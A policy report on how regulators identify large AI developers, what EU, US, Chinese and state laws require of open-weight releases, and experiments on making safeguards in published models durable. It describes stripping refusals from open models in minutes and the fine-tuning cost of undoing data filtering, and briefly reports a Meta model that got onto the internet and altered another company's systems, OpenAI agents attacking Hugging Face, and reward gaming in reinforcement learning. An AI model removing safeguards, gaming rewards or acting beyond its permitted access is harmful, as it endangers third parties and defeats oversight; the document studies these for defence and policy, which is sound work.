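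A spending threshold can identify large developers that a training-compute threshold misses. A company that trains several efficient models at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would escape a 10²⁶ FLOP rule, but it would still pay for researchers, failed experiments and many chips. A hobbyist would spend far less than the threshold. Companies also keep accounts that auditors know how to check.

A spending threshold is less good at catching laboratories that reach the frontier six months late by using published methods. They can spend much less than the leaders and still produce a model that worries people. Financial accounts are also easier to get from a company listed in New York than from a private one in Hangzhou. A conglomerate can spread its costs among subsidiaries, although a rule can deal with that by counting affiliates together.

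Revenue is simpler to measure than research spending but a worse marker. It leaves out a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet and, used alone, would include supermarkets and oil companies. California therefore uses it only together with compute, requiring the most from developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The combination spares small companies but, like the compute test alone, misses a very rich developer that stays below 10²⁶ FLOP.

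### Measuring what the model can do

Since compute and money are stand-ins for ability, a regulator could try to measure ability itself, but any single test soon becomes useless. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Scores then levelled off just above 90 per cent, partly because around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

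The Capabilities Index of Epoch AI gets around this by combining many tests with a method from educational testing. It treats a model's expected score on a test as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test, and a how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores together places old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The scale still runs out if nobody writes harder tests. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that this is happening in the area that matters most for the pace of progress. The full title of its report, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

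The American government already uses a capability marker. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which asks developers to submit powerful models before release, relies on a classified test of hacking ability, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. The cheap open-weight models then available fell below its threshold. A secret test is hard to train for, but a company cannot use it to find out whether the rules apply. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a public screen based on computing or capability, followed by detailed tests that are kept secret. Export controls have long worked this way, with published limits on, for example, the length of encryption keys.

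A threshold based on measured capability would include Z.ai or Moonshot however little they spent. It would miss any model that its developer had not submitted for testing. It would also apply late, because a model has to exist before anybody can test it. That delay is a serious drawback when a company might use the model internally straight away or have the weights stolen.

### Perplexity, and Kaplan's objections

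In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested going back to the measure developers have always used to judge their own training, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes limits based on a base model's score, taken before reinforcement learning. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI. Pachocki meant the limits to pace development, but a regulator could use the same measure to tell which developers are near the frontier.

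The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text. If the logarithms are natural, it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76 (47 per cent), began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

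Perplexity, unlike training compute, reflects improvements in a developer's methods, so an efficient laboratory cannot avoid detection by using fewer chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the figures and published the company's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but argued that loss cannot serve as the limit by itself, chiefly because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the comparison, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which are not comparable with the public ones:

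| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses even though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

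Kaplan also expects developers to game a number that has consequences, and to respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan works for a competitor, but the disagreement is not just commercial, since Pachocki admits in his essay that perplexity misses gains made after pretraining.

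Loss is also hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. Other companies use other texts and cut them into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token because longer tokens are harder to guess. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference in tokens but not the difference in texts. If everyone used the same published text, developers could train on it. A regulator could keep a secret text and run each model on it, which would be simple for open-weight models but would require cooperation for the rest. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals and open-weight developers would accept a cap at all.

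Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks with outside auditors working inside companies, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. That last measure might eventually be a good way to identify large developers too. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel of experts advised California to require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. A company that devotes a million chips to automated research could be about to overtake every other developer, even if none of its finished models is especially large.

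### The small team with a strong model

All of these markers work poorly for a small team that downloads a strong open-weight model and changes it. Suppose the model uses 30 billion weights for each token and the team fine-tunes it on a billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 6 × 30 × 10⁹ × 10⁹, or 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a fifty-thousandth of 10²⁵. A single chip running at the Apertus speed would take about a week to do this much computation, although the team would need several chips to hold the model.

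| Marker | Covers | Misses | The small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers with the largest runs | Efficient laboratories | Outside, unless the original model's compute counts |
| Cluster and chip records | Owners of large data centres | Developers who rent, unless owners name their tenants | Outside |
| Cloud customer checks | Large renters, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies that train on their own chips | Outside |
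| Annual AI spending | Well-funded laboratories, with or without a product | Cheap followers | Outside |
| Revenue | Established sellers | Laboratories with nothing to sell | Outside |
| Measured capability | Makers of strong models, whatever they spent | Developers of untested models | Inside, if the original model is above the line |
| Perplexity | Makers of strong base models | Laboratories that gain mostly from reinforcement learning | Nearly the same score as the original developer |

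Lawmakers who define large developers by compute have to decide whether to count the compute used to train the original model. Counting it makes everyone who fine-tunes a large enough model a large developer, while leaving it out means that practically nobody who modifies a model will ever qualify. SB 1047 would have set a second threshold, treating a fine-tuned version as a new model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The team in the example would need about 170,000 times as much compute to reach it.

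Capability tests have the opposite problem. If a team taught a strong model to write better Welsh, its version would score above the threshold because of somebody else's work. It would be fairer to test both the original and the modified version and regulate the team based on the difference, which would also show whether it had removed safeguards or added a dangerous skill. But people upload new derivatives far faster than a regulator could test them.

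For most modified models, it would be more practical to look for the organisation that published the original, because it can test the model, before anyone downloads it, for what others might turn it into.

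## What current laws require of large developers and of open releases

Most laws on AI models place duties on the organisation that trained the original model and few on the people who adapt it. They differ in how authorities learn of large developers and in what those developers must do before publishing weights. The European Union has the most detailed rules on both.

### The European Union's notification rule

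The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

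Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute, because its own later fine-tuning adds to the same model's total.

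In principle, the Commission can learn of a large model before it exists. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. It cannot base this argument on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still has the risk its safeguards are meant to reduce. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. Models slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP should become easier to exempt as the most advanced models improve.

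The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This power matters most for open-weight models. Last winter's leading Chinese ones were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so compute alone did not require their makers to notify anyone, and the Commission would have to notice such models itself.

### The open-source exemption and its limit

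*Article 53*, also from the European Commission, and the guidelines set out fewer duties for developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

| Duty | General-purpose model | The same under an open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
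| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Despite its name, the exemption does not require a model to be fully open-source. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, but can keep the training code and the data themselves private. The Commission is stricter about the licence. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licences, requires large companies to get separate permission. It also does not qualify if the developer charges for it or requires users to buy support.

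The guidelines allow an open-source developer to take reasonable safety measures, such as verifying who downloads its model, as long as the measures do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country. The developer can also forbid particular uses that would seriously endanger the public. But if it collects personal data from downloaders for any purpose other than security, the Commission treats the data as a form of payment and the developer loses the exemption. A developer could therefore keep a record of who holds its weights without losing its open-source status if it used the record only for security, but developers are not required to keep one.

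Apertus is in the lower tier. Covenant-72B, which strangers trained together over the internet in the most decentralised large run so far, is also above 10²³ FLOP. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model made by a group is usually the coordinator, here presumably Covenant AI, so the Commission would have had someone to contact about the model.

### People who modify a model

The EU's threshold for modifiers is a third of the original training compute, which is very hard to reach. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small team in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a model on a billion tokens, would need more than 9,000 times the compute it used.

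People who neither know the original model's training compute nor can estimate it use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²², if it doesn't. For the model in the example, the fallback is about fifty times stricter than the ordinary rule, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret could subject people who adapt its model to a stricter threshold. The small team would still be far below it.

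Modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes and the data they added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and the modifier also has to notify the European Commission and assess the risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional and presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models.

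The weakness of a compute threshold is that removing a safeguard can take little compute. The underlying test in the guidelines is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. The Commission could therefore in principle pursue someone who made a model much more dangerous with very little compute, though it has given no sign that it plans to.

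### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that meet its thresholds for both compute and revenue to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Unlike European law, it does not require notice before training, so these developers become known mainly through their published frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

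California's law does not exempt open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights, so a company that publishes a model above the threshold must disclose its assessment of the risks. Its framework must also explain how it secures its unreleased weights, but California cannot stop it from releasing them.

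New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large frontier developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike a published framework, an audit could test a company's claims about its own safety practices.

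These laws will probably affect few open releases for now. The leading Chinese open-weight models were far below California's compute threshold last winter, and most community developers have far less than $500 million in revenue. Meta earns more than that, so the laws could affect it if it publishes a large enough model.

### Federal reporting, and then private review

In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about the training run, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order directed the Commerce Department to study published weights but did not restrict them. The department's 2024 report advised monitoring open-weight models rather than limiting them. President Trump rescinded the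 order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

The Biden administration had also issued a rule that month requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights.

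The US government has restricted releases of closed models even though pre-release review is officially voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up that voluntary review, with government access up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) sets out these events and fairly describes them as a de facto licensing system.

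In early August, reports emerged that the review did not cover open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described an exemption for models made by American companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understood the exemption to cover Chinese models as well. Hess also reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

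### Whether review should cover open weights

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, traces the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models' abilities. The campaigners replied that open models let start-ups adapt AI cheaply and compete with the large laboratories. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason why a model that companies can adapt freely should be exempt from a safety review.

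During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's error and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exclusion, the government would review closed models, which Meta can switch off, but not open-weight models, which Meta cannot switch off once they are released.

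Defenders of the exclusion argue that review would be pointless, because anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on those models' answers. This is true but only partly convincing, because a company that runs its own model can withdraw the fine-tuning service or close an account. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves before they test the model, as the Apertus team did. They could then tell the developer what abilities publication would give a malicious user, while it can still decide not to publish.

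The other main argument concerns enforcement. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that a ban would stop law-abiding Americans from downloading the model but not bad actors abroad. MacCarthy points out that American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, so a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where few businesses would want to use it. A ban would probably reduce ordinary use and careless accidents a great deal, but it would do much less to stop the people who most need stopping, capable attackers who already have a copy.

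The exclusion also had a practical justification when the review began. The cheap open-weight models then available fell below the government's hacking threshold, so reviewing them would have taken time and found little. But open models trail the best closed ones by months, so this justifies only delaying their inclusion. A permanent exemption would leave out the first open model to cross the threshold, which is the one most worth reviewing.

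MacCarthy would make review a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would at least avoid the worst outcome, in which American open developers have to wait for approval while their customers download a similar Chinese model.

### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

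- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe plans to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models.
- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
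- **SAFE AI Act:** this discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

It is unclear whether any of them has a special rule for open weights, but their powers would work very differently on open and closed models. Approval before release suits open weights well, provided that publishing the weights counts as a release, while emergency orders suit them badly. The June version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could obey such an order for a model on its own servers, but not for weights it has already published.

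Liability for an attack is hard to assign when one developer publishes a model, a second group fine-tunes it and a third connects it to hacking tools, because it is hard to decide whose "unintended action" the attack was. Always holding the original developer liable would discourage almost any open release. But if that developer were never liable, victims would have to sue people who may have no money.

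Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal, also called the SAFE AI Act, that would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. It comes closer than the other bills to addressing what happens after a model is published, because it could cover tools that remove refusals from open models. Researchers use the same tools to test what a model can do without its refusals, so Congress would need to add an exception for this research.

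Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and several of these ideas have some Republican support. Crowell & Moring still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the president is a Republican.

### China's tiers and its export draft

China, which produces the strongest open-weight models, has so far put few specific limits on them. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Cheung and Wang explain that open models suit the government's view of security, because an army or a bank that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut off its access.

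Several Chinese legal scholars want stricter rules for the most capable models. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed or be opened only within a strictly controlled group. Huang Li, another scholar, would ban the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

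Chen's proposal is not law. But by July the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Some Chinese developers doubt that limits are needed. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has stronger models. That argument may be reasonable for rival armies, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who can rent computing power and may need only one successful attack.

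On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

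The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can control the export of a file that anyone can already download. Officials could still review a model before it is first published, though simplified licensing suggests that their review would be light. Even so, a Chinese licensing requirement could affect the world's supply of strong open models more than any EU or California rule, because the developers who publish most of them are in China. Whether it would make anyone safer depends on what the ministry looked for. If the ministry's aim was to protect China's commercial secrets, it could approve a model that was good at hacking and hold back one with an unusually efficient design.

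### The record of compliance

We can learn from statutes who must report and when, but not whether developers count their training compute honestly or whether a regulator would notice if they didn't. The best evidence on compliance comes from Europe, where the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply.

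The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received requests too. A request does not mean a company has broken the law. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Commission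 does not appear to have imposed any under the model rules by early December.

Compliance with even the simplest duty, publishing a summary of training data, appears patchy. In August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, graded 38 of the 39 summaries the group had found. Most got a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. No developer had named the specific websites it collected text from, although the official template calls for them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Chinese developers, the group could find a summary only from MiniMax. Open-source developers must publish this summary too, so the open-source exemption does not explain the missing summaries for recent DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

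The group judged the summaries by its own reading of the law, and the Commission may be more lenient. The count of missing documents is harder to dispute, though the group admits that some summaries were very hard to find.

Compliance with the notification rule is much harder to assess. The act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the Commission does not seem to have published one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which developers have notified it, or whether it has designated any model below the threshold. There also seems to be no public list of the companies that have registered in New York, and no public record of a penalty under California's SB 53. California did sue OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as the Los Angeles Times reported, but the case is only three weeks old and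 nothing has been established yet. The review in Washington is secret, so the public knows about it mostly from leaks and from the models that companies withdrew.

Regulators' capacity is another limit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the AI Office's safety unit at just over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. That is a reasonable number for studying a dozen leading developers but far too few to follow hundreds of thousands of derivative models. Before its new powers took effect, the Commission also relied on companies to give it access to closed models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to the company's Mythos model, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models.

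Open-weight models were easier to examine. The Commission's Joint Research Centre downloaded Chinese ones and ran them on its own secure machines without negotiating special access with the developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing several. If one proved dangerous, the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk without waiting for a report from its developer.

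Acting on the result would be harder. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall could take effect within hours if the model runs on its developer's servers, but if the weights have been published, it could do little more than remove the official download page and persuade European companies to stop using the model. The Commission has not yet tried to recall either kind of model.

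## Experiments on safeguards in published models

Nobody can recall published weights, so any protection against misuse has to be in the model before release. Researchers have built several kinds of safeguard into models and then tried to break them. So far, the best safeguards make misuse harder but don't prevent it.

Most of these experiments share a design. Researchers give a model a safeguard against one danger, and testers try to undo it by altering the weights within a fixed budget of training steps, tokens or money. The researchers then measure the altered model's skill in the dangerous subject and compare it with that of an otherwise identical model without the safeguard. If the altered model becomes as skilled as the unprotected one, the safeguard has failed. The researchers also measure the model's general usefulness, because a safeguard could reduce dangerous skill by making the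 model worse at everything.

Researchers don't want to teach models how to make weapons, so they test models on stand-in topics. Some use ordinary medicine, and others use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Scores on such exams can be misleading. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

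### Refusals and the Financial Times test

The most common safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. This training leaves the information needed to answer them in the model, so the safeguard works only as long as the model keeps refusing.

In May 2026 the Financial Times tested altered models with Alice, an AI safety group. Using free software and no specialist hardware, the newspaper removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (Financial Times, 2026, reprinted in the Irish Times). The article gives no time for the Google model.

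The test shows that safeguards are easy to remove, but the newspaper did not report whether the answers were correct or whether the models had become worse at other tasks. OpenAI had already answered the second question for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its scores on general benchmarks.

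Google told the newspaper that all open models have this problem and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. But an evaluation of the model as released would miss the danger. Refusals are worth having for the many people who use a model unaltered, but they cannot justify publishing its weights. A developer should publish only if it would release the same model without refusals.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

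A more promising approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded any document that contained at least two words from a suspect list, about 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep about half of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

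The filtered models scored at about chance on biology questions when they had to judge each answer separately, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Testers then trained them on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after their original training.

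They also did not acquire the missing knowledge when testers fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopaedia text, whereas the same fine-tuning quickly undid the added safeguards. This is a considerable advantage for open models, because people who adapt a model for innocent purposes could otherwise disable its protection without realising it.

Withstanding 10,000 steps of training offers less protection against a deliberate attacker than the number suggests. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this much training would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They argue more convincingly that the data would be hard to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000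 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. However, nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

Several later experiments examined whether filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Deleting individual medical tokens harmed the models' knowledge of biology, a related subject, less than deleting whole documents did. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

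Restoring the knowledge was much easier than that figure suggests. It took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a standard "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Deleting whole documents was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with 1.03 billion weights, this raised the fine-tuning needed to undo the safeguard from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, a twentyfold improvement. But by the usual rule of thumb, 2.09 million tokens require

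6 × 1.03 × 10⁹ × 2.09 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

which is about 42 seconds of work for one chip at the speed the Apertus team achieved. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that testers undid every method they tried within a small budget.

Glarou and Jaggi counted the safeguard as undone once the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, which took 42 seconds. That is not the time it takes to make a model dangerous, because a model may pick up the style and vocabulary of such articles well before it can answer hard questions. This probably explains much of the difference between their figure and the 305 million tokens in O'Brien's experiment.

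Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that learn from proteins instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much.

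Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost ability. Fine-tuning the largest model cost between $47 and $79. An attacker could easily find this data, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

The table compares the fine-tuning in these experiments with the training that produced the models, using percentages calculated from the published token counts and compute figures.

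| Experiment | Largest model | Fine-tuning in the test | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology text | 6.9 billion weights | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06 per cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, filtering only | 1.03 billion weights | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005 per cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, with suppression | 1.03 billion weights | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01 per cent |
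| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 3 billion weights | 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.25 to 0.42 per cent |

All these models are small. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovery rose with size and think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. In a very rough extrapolation to a model with 70 billion weights, recovery would cost less than $2,000 in computing if the cost rose in proportion to size, and up to about $43,000 if it rose with the square of size. Either sum might put off a lone amateur, but an organised group could afford it.

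### Knowledge from outside, and models that know too little

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Circuit-breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood testers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

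O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search engine could read the same text without the model. That is a good answer for single facts, but it is less convincing when a capable model could explain and combine papers that a novice would not understand.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a different objection in the Financial Times article. He said that a model that has never seen dangerous material might be too "naive" to recognise a malicious request. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this depends on the type of filter. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often. The document-filtered model hardly distinguished medical questions from ordinary ones.

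Filtering is a reasonable basis for publishing a model if the main worry is amateurs and the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to collect. The developer could keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted researchers. The case for publishing protein models on the same basis is weaker. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary to control access to the models or the data.

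### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch, so many researchers have looked for a durable safeguard they could add to a finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method called TAR as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers had tried.

O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left it out of their own comparison partly for those reasons and partly because it was expensive and delicate to run. Across the published work, they found that testers could consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

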